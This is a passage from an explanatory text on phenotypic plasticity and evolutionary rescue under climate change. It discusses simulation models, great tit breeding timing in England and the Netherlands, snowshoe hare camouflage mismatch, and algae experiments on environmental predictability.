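In 2010, Lande and Luis-Miguel Chevin added population size and a cost of plasticity to Lande's model, and assumed that the population starts at the largest size its habitat can support. *Phenotypic plasticity in evolutionary rescue experiments* (Chevin, Gallet and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results. Existing plasticity makes the shift less severe and slows the initial decline, while the evolution of more plasticity speeds up adaptation. If the shift is large enough for the benefit of a steeper slope to exceed its cost from the beginning, most of the rescue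 comes from the evolution of plasticity. After smaller shifts, populations recover without much change in their average slope.

The 2010 model assumes straight reaction norms, many genes of small effect, constant genetic variances, and plasticity that already shifts traits in the right direction. Chevin, Gallet and colleagues expect many organisms to violate all of these assumptions to some extent, and at the time they knew of hardly any experiments that combined plasticity with rescue. The best laboratory evidence on rescue itself came from yeast in salty water, where larger starting populations were more likely to survive. This seems to be because they were more likely to contain a single variant that restored growth, whereas in the worked example a larger population survives because it can decline for longer before going extinct.

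### Simulated populations after a jump

Waddington imagined constant conditions before and after the shift. In 2017, Scheiner and colleagues tested this scenario in simulations that track every individual, so a population can go extinct by chance.

Each simulated individual had ten genes with fixed effects on its trait and ten plastic genes, whose effects grew with the distance from the old environment. In each generation, at most 256 adults bred as females, and each produced four young. The closer a young animal's trait was to the optimum, the more likely it was to survive. One unit is the distance at which survival drops to 61%. After 1,000 generations of constant conditions, the optimum either jumped by two to four units or began to rise steadily. Scheiner and colleagues followed the populations for 500 generations after a jump and for 1,000 during a steady rise, and ran each combination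 of settings 1,000 times. At the start, the average individual had either no plasticity or enough to cover a fifth of the change.

Plasticity affected survival only after intermediate jumps, because every population survived small ones and died out after large ones. The populations that died out almost always did so by generation 20, so a response that takes hundreds of generations could not have saved them.

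A rough calculation from these settings shows why a population's survival is decided so early. If we ignore genetic differences between individuals, a perfectly adapted population leaves 2.8 surviving young per adult. After a jump of three units it leaves 0.30, and without evolution 256 adults would be gone in about five generations. If plasticity covers a fifth of the jump, the figure rises to 0.67, which gives the population about three times as long to evolve. Scheiner and colleagues found that some initial plasticity greatly raised survival when plasticity did not itself reduce fitness.

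Costs of plasticity changed this result. The simulations used a constitutive cost, which depended on the plastic genes themselves. A separate setting, from 0 to 1, determined how strongly those genes moved the trait. When the setting is low, an individual needs plastic genes with large values to produce even a modest response, so the same response has a higher cost. If plasticity covers a fifth of the change, the cost is 2% of the young at a setting of 1 and 39% at 0.2. The next table gives the surviving young per adult in the first generation, calculated in the same rough way.

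| Population | Jump of 2 units | Jump of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| No plasticity | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| A fifth covered, no cost | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| A fifth covered, with cost, strong plastic genes (1) | 1.46 | 0.66 |
| A fifth covered, with cost, weak plastic genes (0.2) | 0.90 | 0.41 |

With weak plastic genes, a jump of two units turns a population that could just replace itself into one that shrinks. After a jump of three units, the same costly plasticity is better than none. This fits the simulations, in which costly plasticity hindered rescue after smaller jumps, where it offered little benefit. The costs reduced survival sharply at settings of 0.2 and 0.4 when populations started out plastic, but only modestly at 0.8 and 1.

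Scheiner and colleagues also tried a different drawback, in which plastic development was less accurate than fixed development. This had little effect on survival.

In the simulations, a crash could also reduce a population's capacity to evolve. Where the plastic genes were weak, selection quickly used up the available variation while the population was still far from the optimum. Adaptation slowed, and sped up again only after the survivors had multiplied and new mutations had accumulated. Lande's model cannot produce this slowdown because it holds variance constant.

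### Why assimilation may come too late

In the surviving populations, plasticity usually rose within the first 25 generations. If it carried no fitness penalty, it then stayed at that level, because in constant conditions an individual that reaches the optimum by adjusting is as fit as one whose genes put it there directly. When plasticity carried a penalty or was inaccurate, genes that set the trait directly replaced it, but this generally took hundreds of generations. Inaccuracy reduced plasticity substantially within 200 generations only if it accounted for at least 40% of all the variation in the trait, far more than Scheiner and colleagues had seen in real organisms.

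Few habitats stay constant for that long, and any further change would favour plasticity again. Assimilation could still follow a rescue, but in these simulations it began long after the rescue was over.

Waddington's theory has a further difficulty. Assimilation requires plasticity to be costly or inaccurate, since otherwise nothing removes it. But if plasticity was already costly before the shift, when the population had no use for it, selection should have removed it then. Only new mutations could keep some of it in the population. Scheiner and colleagues gave plastic genes the same fairly high mutation rate as fixed ones, but the only estimate they knew of, for the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, suggested that mutation creates about half as much variation in plasticity as in the traits themselves. One possible explanation is that plasticity is costly only when expressed. Unexpressed plasticity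 could then build up freely in the old environment and become costly in the new one.

Scheiner and colleagues knew of no case in nature that meets Waddington's strict definition of genetic assimilation. Tiger snakes on islands with large prey are among the closest. In recently founded populations, young snakes grow bigger heads when they eat bigger prey, while in older populations the large heads are no longer a plastic response. However, the researchers did not measure genetic variance, selection or how much the environment varied, so the process behind the pattern is uncertain. In an experiment that selected nematode worms for surviving heat shock, plasticity decreased at the temperature used for selection but increased at higher and lower ones, whereas assimilation should have reduced it at all of them.

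Lande's model seems to contradict these conclusions because it includes an assimilation phase, but most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Conditions in his model fluctuate, which maintains some plasticity before the shift and selects against too much of it afterwards. Waddington assumed a constant environment and no fitness penalty for plasticity, so selection would neither maintain plasticity before the shift nor reduce it afterwards. Chevin and Lande also assumed a constant environment in 2010, but they always included a fitness penalty.

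### Adding random fluctuations

In their 2020 paper, Scheiner and colleagues added fluctuations to their own simulations. In each generation, the conditions at birth and the conditions the young later had to survive varied around the average, with a correlation of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 between them. Over the 2,000 generations before the shift, the populations evolved an average slope equal to that correlation, where a slope of 1 would follow the optimum exactly. Unlike the earlier populations, they therefore already had a good deal of plasticity shaped by selection when the shift came.

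With free plasticity, almost all populations survived jumps that had killed populations in the constant version, unless the plastic genes were very weak. Plasticity often came close to its peak in about ten generations. It then declined towards its old level, as in Lande's model, but Scheiner and colleagues found that this could take up to 100,000 generations. That is more than 3,000 years for water fleas in a laboratory and about 800,000 years for red deer.

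They suggest that genetic variance explains why their populations were so much slower than Lande's. The rapid initial evolution of steeper slopes used up nearly all the variation in the plastic genes, so later selection had very little to act on until mutation supplied more. Lande held the variance constant, so his populations never ran out. If the simulations are right, a species' present plasticity may reflect a crisis in its distant past rather than the conditions it lives in now.

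Larger fluctuations lowered survival when plasticity had a fitness cost, but had little effect when it did not. Plasticity had no cost during the equilibration period, so populations built it up freely. After the shift, the cost reduced their fitness in the generations when they were already closest to extinction. Plasticity then fell much faster than in the cost-free runs, and genes whose effects did not depend on the environment took over the adaptation. This is the closest either set of simulations comes to Waddington's sequence, in which plasticity first keeps a population alive and is then replaced by fixed genetic effects.

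### When the change does not stop

The same simulated populations also faced a steadily rising optimum. In the 2017 version, all populations without plasticity survived a rise of 0.05 units per generation, but none survived 0.15. When plasticity carried no fitness penalty, nearly all survived rates of up to 0.2, unless they started without plasticity and the genes for it had weak effects. The critical-rate formula treats plasticity as constant, but in these simulations the reaction norm's slope evolved until plastic changes almost kept pace with the optimum. After that, little further genetic change was needed.

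When plasticity carried a fitness penalty, no population survived a rise faster than 0.2. Plastic genes with a strength of 0.1 to 0.3 made survival less likely than it was without plasticity, and they made it more likely only at strengths of 0.6 or higher. Even at full strength, plasticity covered only about 80% of the change, and fixed genes covered the rest.

The extinctions also happened at different times. Populations whose plasticity carried no fitness penalty mostly died out early or not at all. Those whose plasticity did carry a penalty kept evolving more of it for the full 1,000 generations, and died out at an increasing rate as the penalty grew. In the version with fluctuations, plasticity first declined for 10 to 20 generations, because the optimum had barely moved and there was little to adjust to. After a quiet period, plasticity and extinctions rose together.

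Plasticity drove these populations extinct, although they did not need it to survive. At 0.06 units per generation, more than 90% of populations whose plastic genes had no effect on the trait survived. Selection favoured plasticity anyway, probably because its effect grows with the distance from the old environment. After hundreds of generations of change, a slightly steeper slope moves an individual's trait much further towards the optimum than a typical mutation in a fixed gene would. This gives the individual an advantage over its neighbours, but the harm builds up across the population. Scheiner and colleagues describe this as a form of evolutionary suicide, in which natural selection leads a population towards extinction. Nunney's model led to a similar outcome for a different reason.

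The results that assume plasticity carries no fitness penalty are best read as an upper limit on how much it helps populations survive. When the model included fluctuations, some populations kept up with a rise of 1.2 units per generation for 1,000 generations, but only because the model doesn't limit how far an individual can adjust. Scheiner and colleagues cite a survey of plants in which about half of the traits were not plastic and only about a third were plastic in a useful direction.

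*Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* (Romero‐Mujalli, Rochow and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the simulations with capped reaction norms, did include such limits, though plasticity itself could not evolve. When the environment moved beyond the range in which individuals could adjust, genetic differences that plasticity had concealed began to affect the trait, giving selection new variation to act on. Plasticity helped most when good and bad years came in runs, and it mattered especially for species that produce few young. Species that produce many could cope with fluctuations through genetic change alone, unless the underlying trend was too fast.

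## Great tits and earlier springs

Applying the critical-rate formula to a wild population takes decades of records on a trait, its moving optimum and the fate of individual animals. Researchers have such records for two populations of great tits, small woodland songbirds that readily nest in boxes. One lives in Wytham Woods near Oxford and the other in the Hoge Veluwe National Park in the Netherlands. Springs have become warmer at both sites. The English birds have kept pace with the timing of the food their chicks need, while the Dutch birds have fallen almost two weeks behind it. Neither population has died out.

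### Predicting the caterpillar peak

Great tits feed their chicks mostly on caterpillars, which are plentiful in an oak wood for only a short time in late spring. Chicks need the most food when they are about nine days old. A typical Dutch female lays nine eggs, one a day, and incubates them for twelve days, so she has to start laying about 30 days before the caterpillars peak. Caterpillars grow faster in warm springs, so they peak earlier.

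A female therefore has to choose her laying date from cues that predict the peak, and the best studied cue is early spring temperature. Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, found that average laying dates in the Hoge Veluwe follow the temperature between 11 March and 20 April most closely. The caterpillar peak follows the temperature between 22 March and 16 May. Weather after a female has laid can still move the peak, and she can only partly compensate by changing when she incubates.

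In the critical-rate model, the trait is laying date and the environment is spring temperature. The optimum is the laying date that makes the chicks' greatest need for food coincide with the caterpillar peak. For each degree of warming, a female lays b days earlier, which is her plasticity, and the caterpillars peak B days earlier.

### Wytham Woods

Between 1961 and 2007, the average laying date at Wytham became about 14 days earlier, with the change beginning in the mid-1970s. Charmantier, McCleery and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity in Response to Climate Change*, found that the caterpillars had shifted similarly, so the interval between laying and the caterpillar peak showed no trend. Those years included the two warmest early springs in 349 years of English temperature records.

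Their main evidence for plasticity came from females that bred in more than one year. They measured spring warmth by adding up the daily maximum temperatures from 1 March to 25 April, so a day that reaches 12 °C contributes 12 degree-days. For each extra degree-day, an individual female laid 0.071 days earlier, almost the same as the shift of 0.074 days in the population's average.

Two other findings are evidence against evolution as the main cause. The average laying date closely follows the temperature of the same spring. An evolutionary response would reflect selection in the previous year, and one spring's weather poorly predicts the next's. Charmantier and colleagues also calculated that, with a heritability of 0.16, a genetic shift of this size would require selection at least four times as strong as they had measured.

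They concluded that plasticity alone had produced the change, but these figures don't quite support that. Spring warmth rose by 127 degree-days over the study, which at 0.071 days per degree-day accounts for about nine days of the 14-day shift. The selection they measured could have produced up to a quarter of the shift, or about three and a half days.

Later data make a large genetic contribution look less likely, because the caterpillars also moved further than expected, and by a similar amount. In *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*, López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026) followed more than 12,000 breeding attempts at Wytham from 1965 to 2023. Spring temperatures rose by 1.88 °C, laying moved forward by 16.5 days and the caterpillars by about 16. Vedder and colleagues estimated that each degree brings laying forward by 4.98 days and the caterpillar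 peak by 5.30, so that much warming should have moved both by only nine or ten days. The comparison is rough, because the warming figure covers a longer part of the spring than Vedder's estimates do. Still, if birds and insects both moved further than the measured warming can explain, the temperature measure probably misses something that affects both.

The Wytham birds therefore still keep pace with the caterpillars, and López-Idiáquez and colleagues found no change in the mismatch over the six decades. By laying earlier, the birds have also kept the temperature they experience while breeding almost constant. The most chicks left the nest when the temperature during laying was about 11.6 °C, and fewer did when it was colder or warmer. This relationship weakened once the team accounted for the mismatch, which suggests that temperature affects the number of chicks partly through the food supply.

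López-Idiáquez and colleagues attribute the shift to plasticity and did not estimate genetic change. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* leaves open the possibility of genetic change. Variation in laying date within the population has fallen by roughly half over 60 years, which could be an indirect sign of strong selection, but nobody has yet shown that the genes for laying date at Wytham have shifted.

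### The Hoge Veluwe

In the 1970s, Dutch great tits also bred in time for the caterpillar peak. Since then, the peak has shifted earlier much faster than the birds' breeding has. Reed, Jenouvrier and Visser (2013), in *Phenological mismatch strongly affects individual fitness but not population demography*, put the resulting mismatch at almost two weeks.

In 2005, this population seemed well placed to solve the problem by evolving. Nussey, Postma and colleagues, in *Selection on heritable phenotypic plasticity in a wild bird population*, estimated a reaction norm for each of 833 females that had bred in more than one year between 1973 and 2004. Females differed in how strongly they responded to warmth, and the heritability of this difference was 0.30 (standard error 0.14). The more responsive females left more young that survived to breed, and their advantage grew as the mismatch widened.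 Heritable differences in slope and selection for steeper slopes drive the rapid phase of Lande's model.

Ramakers and colleagues extended the records to 2016 and found almost no differences in slope, heritable or otherwise. They traced the earlier result to the 2005 analysis's assumption that laying dates were equally scattered in all years. Laying dates are in fact more scattered in warm springs, and the analysis treated this extra spread as evidence that females had different slopes, which would make their laying dates diverge as the temperature rose. When Ramakers and colleagues let the scatter vary with temperature, the differences between slopes nearly vanished. They also simulated populations with very small differences in slope, and analyses that assumed equal scatter often found large ones. Charmantier and colleagues had already found no detectable differences among the Wytham females,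 so neither population has much variation in plasticity for selection to act on.

A stronger response to temperature would not have solved the Dutch birds' problem. For each degree of early-spring warmth, the birds lay 3.28 days earlier and the optimum laying date moves forward by 3.15 days. But at the same early-spring temperature, the optimum was about eight days earlier in 1988–2001 than in 1973–1987, and it stayed at about that level afterwards. One possible cause is warming in late April and May, which speeds up the caterpillars' development after the females have used early-spring temperatures to time their laying.

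The critical-rate formula is incomplete because it compares only the two slopes. It implies that a population whose slope nearly equals that of the optimum can follow almost any rate of warming, but the Dutch birds fell behind because the same cue came to predict a different date.

To catch up, the population has to evolve a lower line, and females do differ genetically in the height of theirs. Ramakers and colleagues used the selection they had measured to predict that the line should have moved by 2.3 days from 1988 to 2016, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.2. Generations of about two years slow the response, and selection acts on only half of the parents because only females lay eggs. Without these two effects, the prediction would have been 10.3 days. The observed line did not clearly move, which is compatible with such a small predicted change. Selection for earlier laying also weakened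 after 2002, possibly because the best date had begun to vary much more from year to year.

Immigrant birds can also change a population's genetic make-up. *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change* (2026) separates genetic change in another trait, clutch size, into the effects of deaths, locally born recruits and immigrants. Ramakers and colleagues' records for laying date end in 2016, so they can't show whether the Hoge Veluwe birds have since begun to catch up.

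### Where the 500-fold figure comes from

Vedder and colleagues asked what would happen at Wytham if the birds could not adjust. They put field estimates into the formula of Chevin and colleagues:

- additive genetic variance in laying date: 2.62 days squared
- strength of stabilising selection, γ: 0.0061
- generation time: 1.81 years
- r_max: 0.49 per year, so a well-timed population with plenty of room would grow by about 63% a year

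They compared these critical rates with a forecast that springs at Wytham would warm by 0.030 °C per year under high greenhouse-gas emissions. To allow for measurement error, they repeated the calculation 100,000 times, drawing every input except r_max at random from its range of uncertainty.

| | With the observed plasticity | With no plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between B and b (days per °C) | 0.32 | 5.30 |
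| Critical rate (°C per year) | 0.47 | 0.028 |
| Share of draws with a critical rate below 0.030 | 0.1% | 60% |

Dividing 60% by 0.1% gives 600, and Vedder and colleagues report that the risk of extinction is more than 500 times higher without plasticity. Other authors then repeated the number with fewer qualifications. In *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments*, Morris (2014) cites it as empirical confirmation that plasticity buys time for evolution. *Multidimensional environmental influences on timing of breeding in a tree swallow population* states that plasticity lowers the Wytham birds' extinction risk about 500-fold. In *Adapting to Change*, a summary for general readers, Chase (2013) restates the 60% as the chance that a population without plasticity would die out.

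Nobody has observed a great tit population without plasticity. The percentages describe uncertainty about the inputs, and an "extinction" is a draw in which the critical rate is below the forecast. The ratio is also fragile because its denominator is about a hundred draws out of 100,000, so it depends on how often several inputs are badly wrong at once. Its numerator is roughly half the draws because 0.028 is so near 0.030. On the best estimates, the population without plasticity could just survive the 0.025 °C per year that the same forecasts give under medium emissions.

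Some corrections would strengthen the case for plasticity. Murray and colleagues' halving, which accounts for selection acting only through females, would reduce the 0.028 to 0.014, below even the low-emissions forecast of 0.021. Vedder and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but expect that errors in their inputs mostly led them to underestimate the population's ability to evolve. They also had to assume that the cue stays reliable in springs warmer than any on record, that the optimum does not fluctuate at random and that generations do not overlap.

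The formula also leaves out time. With the Wytham values and warming of 0.030 °C per year, a population that started well matched but had no plasticity would take about 330 years to begin shrinking, or about 145 years if selection through females alone halves its rate of evolution. The caterpillars' timing has advanced by 0.27 days per year since 1965, faster than this forecast implies. At that pace, a population without plasticity would have been about 12 days late by 2023, and its growth rate would have fallen to roughly half of r_max. The model therefore implies that the Wytham birds would probably still be there without plasticity.

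The calculation does support the more modest conclusion that plasticity greatly increases the margin of safety. In Vedder and colleagues' calculations for other birds, that margin mattered most for long-lived species. Wytham's close match may also be unusual. The team cites an analysis of British records in which animals that eat other animals had advanced their timing only about half as fast as the species below them in the food chain.

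### Does mismatch reduce the population?

The birds of the Hoge Veluwe have been breeding late for decades, so they offer a partial test of the effects of breeding late. Reed and colleagues analysed 3,472 breeding records from 37 years and distinguished two easily confused comparisons, one between early and late females within the same year and the other between years when the whole population was well timed and years when it was late.

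Within a year, females that laid late did worse at almost every stage. They laid fewer eggs, more often failed to raise any chicks and left fewer recruits, the young that return to breed. Reed and colleagues' estimates imply that in a year with a 14-day mismatch, a female laying one day later than average would have about 9% fewer recruits. Between years, each extra day of mismatch reduced the average female's recruits by only about 2.5%, and adult survival did not change. The number of breeding birds and the size of the autumn crop of beech nuts, an important winter food, had much larger effects.

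Density dependence, in which individuals survive or reproduce better when there are fewer of them, can explain much of this difference. Suppose a wood has enough winter food for 100 young birds. If 600 leave the nest in a good summer and 450 in a bad one, 100 survive the winter either way. Early females still have an advantage because their chicks make up more of the 100, so selection can be strong while the population stays the same size. Reed and colleagues had no direct evidence of reduced competition among the young, but early broods gained most in the years with the largest mismatch, as this explanation predicts.

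*Population growth in a wild bird is buffered against phenological mismatch* (2013), a related analysis of the same population, found that year-to-year changes in mismatch had not affected population growth. Mismatch still reduces the number of recruits. At 2.5% a day, a 14-day mismatch would reduce it by about 30%, though the uncertainty runs from 2% to almost 50%. Reed and colleagues estimate that having 25 fewer breeding females would raise the number of recruits per female enough to offset that loss. Their records average 94 first clutches a year, so the mismatch could in principle make the population about a quarter smaller without putting it on course for extinction. Immigrants may also replace some of the missing birds, since the study area is open to birds from the surrounding woods.

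Chevin and colleagues leave density dependence out of their model. They justify this for populations that poor adaptation keeps well below the number their habitat can support, but neither wood's population fits that description. The omission matters less for the final threshold, because a population that cannot grow even when uncrowded will die out, but it matters a great deal for interpreting field data. For decades, crowding can hide a decline in a population's capacity to grow, so researchers cannot infer from stable numbers that a population is coping, or from a growing mismatch that it is about to decline.

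The link between timing and numbers also varies between places. At Wytham, recruitment is lower in years with strong selection for early laying, and Vedder and colleagues report that the match with the caterpillars explains about 13% of the variation in annual population growth. Reed and colleagues note that mismatch has accompanied declines in some long-distance migrants. Morris distinguishes showing that plasticity is useful in new conditions from showing that a population persisted because of it. The Wytham records show that plasticity is useful, since the population has grown while tracking its food. Without a comparable population that lacks plasticity, they can't show that the birds persisted because of it.

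Marcel Visser, one of the researchers on the Dutch study, has said that density dependence gives the birds time in which they may evolve. So far they have evolved little. The optimum has dropped by about eight days, and Ramakers and colleagues expected evolution to make up about two of those days by 2016, but they could not detect even that much change.

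## Snowshoe hares and zebrafish: plastic responses that fall short

Like the Dutch great tits, snowshoe hares in North America rely on a cue that has become misleading. They turn white for the winter and brown for the summer, and day length is the main trigger of both moults. Day length on a given date does not change with the climate at all, but warming shortens the season in which snow covers the ground. A white hare on brown ground is easy to see, and predators cause 85–100% of hare deaths.

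### A coat that follows the calendar

In *Camouflage mismatch in seasonal coat color due to decreased snow duration*, Mills, Zimova and colleagues (2013) tracked 148 radio-collared hares in western Montana. About once a week, they located each hare and estimated what percentage of its coat was white and what percentage of the ground within ten metres snow covered. They counted a hare as mismatched if the two percentages differed by at least 60 points. The three-year study happened to include snow seasons close to the shortest and longest of recent decades.

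The hares nevertheless began each moult on about the same date every year, and the autumn moult always took about 40 days. Only the pace of the spring moult varied. In 2011, when the spring was cold and the snow lasted, hares finished turning brown 16 days later than in 2010. Zimova, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage*, found much the same at a second, higher site. They also found that mismatched hares did not hide better, flee sooner or choose resting places that suited their colour.

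Plasticity helps an animal cope with warming only if the cue it responds to changes with the climate. Snowshoe hares change colour twice a year, but their autumn response to late snow is close to zero, so each day of delay adds roughly a day of mismatch, as it would for an animal with no plasticity. Mills and colleagues forecast that the main snow season at their site would be 29–35 days shorter by mid-century and 40–69 days shorter by the end of the century. If the hares keep their present moult dates, they would be mismatched for between 39 and 68 days a year, up from about 9.

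Later work found more flexibility in spring. Kumar, Zimova and colleagues (2020), in *Snow-mediated plasticity does not prevent camouflage mismatch*, compared two springs at another Montana site. In 2013 the snow season ended about 20 days earlier than in 2014. The hares also began to moult 20 days earlier, but they moulted more slowly and finished only 10 days earlier, so by this measure plasticity covered half of the change. White hares on bare ground made up 23% of sightings in 2013 and 2% in 2014. These percentages come from fewer than 60 sightings a year, but the difference is in the same direction as in the study published in 2013, where the figures were 15% and 1%. Hares of every colour preferred to rest where there was less snow, which worsens the mismatch for white ones.

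Few hares live long enough for researchers to observe their moult in two springs, so most of these comparisons are between different individuals. Zimova and colleagues followed only one hare through two springs. It shifted its moult by 15–20 days, which supports plasticity as the explanation.

Hares elsewhere show the same difference between the seasons. *Seasonal Coat Colour Moult and Mismatch in Ezo Mountain Hares* (2026) reports that in Hokkaido, Japan, the autumn moult mainly follows the date, while the spring moult also follows the snow. Most of the mismatch there occurs in autumn. In *Seasonal coat-colour moulting phenology of snowshoe hares in a Yukon boreal forest* (2025), Ghimirey, Kenney and colleagues used seven years of photographs from automatic cameras in north-western Canada. They found no trend in the dates of either moult, although mismatch tended to increase.

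### What the wrong colour costs

In *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016) measured how mismatch affects survival by tracking 186 collared hares at the two earlier Montana sites. Predators killed 124 of them. Weekly survival was 96% for hares that matched their background, 92% for those at 60% contrast and 89% for those at full contrast. The interval around the estimated effect is wide, running from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

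Under high emissions, the hares would spend about eight more weeks a year mismatched by the end of the century. The weekly losses of a few percentage points would together cut their annual survival by about a quarter. Zimova and colleagues put this decline into a population model to calculate the factor by which hare numbers would change each year.

| Emissions | Without extra mismatch | Mid-century | Late century |
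|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-low | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| High | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.88 |

A factor of 0.88 means that the population shrinks by 12% a year. Zimova and colleagues consider this cautious because they applied the rate for 60% contrast to every mismatched week. Other choices could make the forecast overstate the decline. The model leaves out evolution and holds births and other deaths constant, so the population doesn't benefit from less crowding as it shrinks, though the Dutch great tits seem to. The starting value is also uncertain because it comes from a nearby population studied a decade earlier. Weekly survival rates in that population imply that about a third of adults lived through a year, whereas only 9% of the collared hares would have.

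The harm from a mismatched coat may also differ between regions. In *Does coat colour influence survival?*, Oli, Kenney and colleagues (2023) analysed 43 years of trapping data on 4,494 hares in the Yukon. Hares that were whiter in autumn survived the winter better, while coat colour in spring made no detectable difference to survival over the summer. Snow lies there for seven or eight months, so a hare that turns white early is not mismatched for long. Winter coats also insulate better than summer ones.

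The Yukon hares' average whiteness in autumn fell by about half a percentage point a year, so over decades even the autumn coat may be less fixed than a few years of data suggest. Selection through winter survival can't explain the trend, because it favoured the whiter hares. It is unclear whether the hares adjusted or something else changed.

### Hares that stay brown

Where snow is scarce, some snowshoe hares replace their brown summer coat with a brown winter coat instead of a white one. In *Adaptive Introgression Underlies Polymorphic Seasonal Camouflage in Snowshoe Hares*, Jones, Mills and colleagues (2018) traced this heritable difference to variants of the pigmentation gene Agouti. A hare stays brown only if it inherits the brown variant from both parents. One white female with a single copy of the brown variant gave birth in captivity to both white and brown young.

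Snowshoe hares acquired the brown variant by interbreeding with black-tailed jackrabbits. The variant became common in the Pacific Northwest between 3,000 and 15,000 years ago, after the ice sheet there had retreated. *The origin and spread of locally adaptive seasonal camouflage in snowshoe hares* attributes much of the delay between the interbreeding and the spread to the fact that a hare needs two copies of the variant to have a brown winter coat.

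If 1% of the Agouti copies in a population are the brown variant, only one hare in 10,000 has two of them, and selection can favour only those hares. If brown hares had a 2% advantage, close to what Jones and colleagues estimated for the past spread, the variant would need about 4,600 generations to rise from 1% to 10% of copies, but only about 500 more to reach 50%. A stronger advantage would shorten both times in proportion. A population that already has many brown hares can therefore respond far sooner than one in which the variant is rare.

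In *Winter Coat Color Polymorphisms Identify Global Hotspots for Evolutionary Rescue*, Mills, Bragina and colleagues (2018) used the winter colours of 2,713 animals from eight species, including hares, weasels and the Arctic fox, to predict where white and brown individuals occur together. If snow lasted 30–50 fewer days, many white populations would need to become mixed, and many mixed ones would need to become brown. That change could start in the mixed zones, which could also supply brown variants to neighbouring all-white populations, but at most 10% of the area where several species' mixed zones overlap is protected.

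The Montana hares in the survival study do not seem to live in such a zone, since Jones and colleagues found only the white variant in their Montana sample. The hares do vary in when they molt. For about seven weeks a year, some hares in a population are more than 50 percentage points whiter than others. Selection could shift the timing if these differences are heritable, but nobody knows how heritable they are.

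Winter colour can change quickly when the variation is present. According to *Introgression drives repeated evolution of winter coat color polymorphism in hares*, people brought mountain hares from Fennoscandia to the Faroe Islands in 1855. The hares were white in winter at first, but within about 65 years all of them were grey in winter, which is rare in Fennoscandia. This heritable change was fast but, as with the Felbrigg water fleas, it has not been shown to have rescued the population. Chevin and Bridle give two reasons why rescue is rarely demonstrated in the wild. Extinction depends partly on chance, so estimating its probability takes many replicate populations, and a successful rescue may be visible only as a brief decline.

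### When a cue becomes less reliable

Day length misleads the hares in a consistent direction, because the snow now arrives later and melts earlier than the calendar implies. A cue can also be right on average and yet match conditions less closely from one year or generation to the next. Suppose the optimum fluctuates with variance V, and individuals adjust to a cue that varies as much as the conditions they will later face. Let ρ be the correlation between the two, and let s be the slope of the reaction norm as a share of the optimum's slope, b/B. Then

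average squared mismatch = V × (1 − 2sρ + s²)

The best slope is s = ρ, which the simulated populations of Scheiner and colleagues evolved. Without plasticity, the mismatch is V. A plastic population has a larger mismatch than this when s is more than twice ρ, because it adjusts strongly to a signal that is mostly noise.

The population in the next table evolved with a correlation of 0.9, so its slope is 0.9. Its growth rate follows the rule from the sudden-shift example, 0.14 − d²/102. The optimum's fluctuations have a standard deviation of 3 units, and a shift in average conditions has left the population 3 units behind on average.

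| Correlation after the shift | Mismatch from fluctuations, as a share of V | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.003 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | −0.076 |

The shift in the average is the same in every row. If the cue stays reliable, the population grows despite the shift, but if the correlation falls to 0.45, the population shrinks and its plasticity no longer protects it from the fluctuations.

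Ashander and colleagues studied this combination in the 2016 model whose notation appeared earlier, with plasticity free to evolve. They simultaneously changed the average environment and its predictability, meaning how closely conditions at one time resemble those shortly before. Lower predictability raised the risk of extinction because fluctuations reduced the population's fitness more while it was still recovering from the shift. A large shift in the average favours a steeper reaction norm, as in Lande's rapid phase, but a less reliable cue favours a flatter one.

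Real populations have other ways to cope with variation. Botero and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated four of them: reversible plasticity, irreversible plasticity, genetic change that follows the environment, and bet-hedging, in which a lineage gives up some average success for a lower risk of disaster, for instance by producing varied offspring. Each strategy evolved and dominated in its own range of conditions, defined by how predictable the environment was and how long its cycles lasted compared with a lifetime.

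In the simulations, populations usually survived large changes that stayed within one range. When a change, even a small one, carried them across a boundary, most collapsed quickly and many died out. In the table above, by contrast, growth declines smoothly as the cue gets worse. The collapses are abrupt because a population that crosses a boundary needs a different way of coping, not just a slightly different slope. A population's past success is therefore a poor guide to how much more change it can take, and field biologists would struggle to locate such a boundary before a population crossed it.

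Fluctuations can also make survival depend on chance. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* (2025) models wildflowers whose leaves respond to the date of snowmelt. A simulated population of hybrid plants always died out without plasticity, but had a 60% chance of rescue with plasticity and randomly varying snowmelt. The time before the population began to grow ranged from zero to nearly three centuries, depending heavily on the first few years.

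### Testing the prediction on algae

If unreliable cues make strong plasticity harmful, populations exposed to them should evolve less of it. Biologists can rarely test this in nature, where they do not control how predictable conditions are. Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, tested it with *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that tolerates very salty water. They exposed 32 lines to randomly fluctuating salinity for 500 generations, and varied how well each salinity predicted the next from line to line.

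As expected, the lines grown in less predictable salinity evolved less plastic cell morphology. The difference appeared mostly when the populations were growing slowly. Microbiologists usually measure cells during rapid growth, so they could easily have missed it.

*Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity* describes a related experiment with 25 populations over more than 200 generations. The researchers measured how the algae's growth rate depended on both their current and previous salinity. The average salinity and the size of its fluctuations clearly affected what evolved, while their predictability had a statistically significant but weak effect. Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability*, that plasticity had also evolved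 at the molecular level.

The algal results support the prediction about which slopes evolve, more strongly for cell form than for growth. They do not test the claim about extinction, because each line lived under one regime of fluctuations and never had to survive a sudden loss of predictability. The algae also had 500 generations to evolve, which would take snowshoe hares centuries, while the forecasts of snow loss span less than one century.

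### Zebrafish near their upper limit

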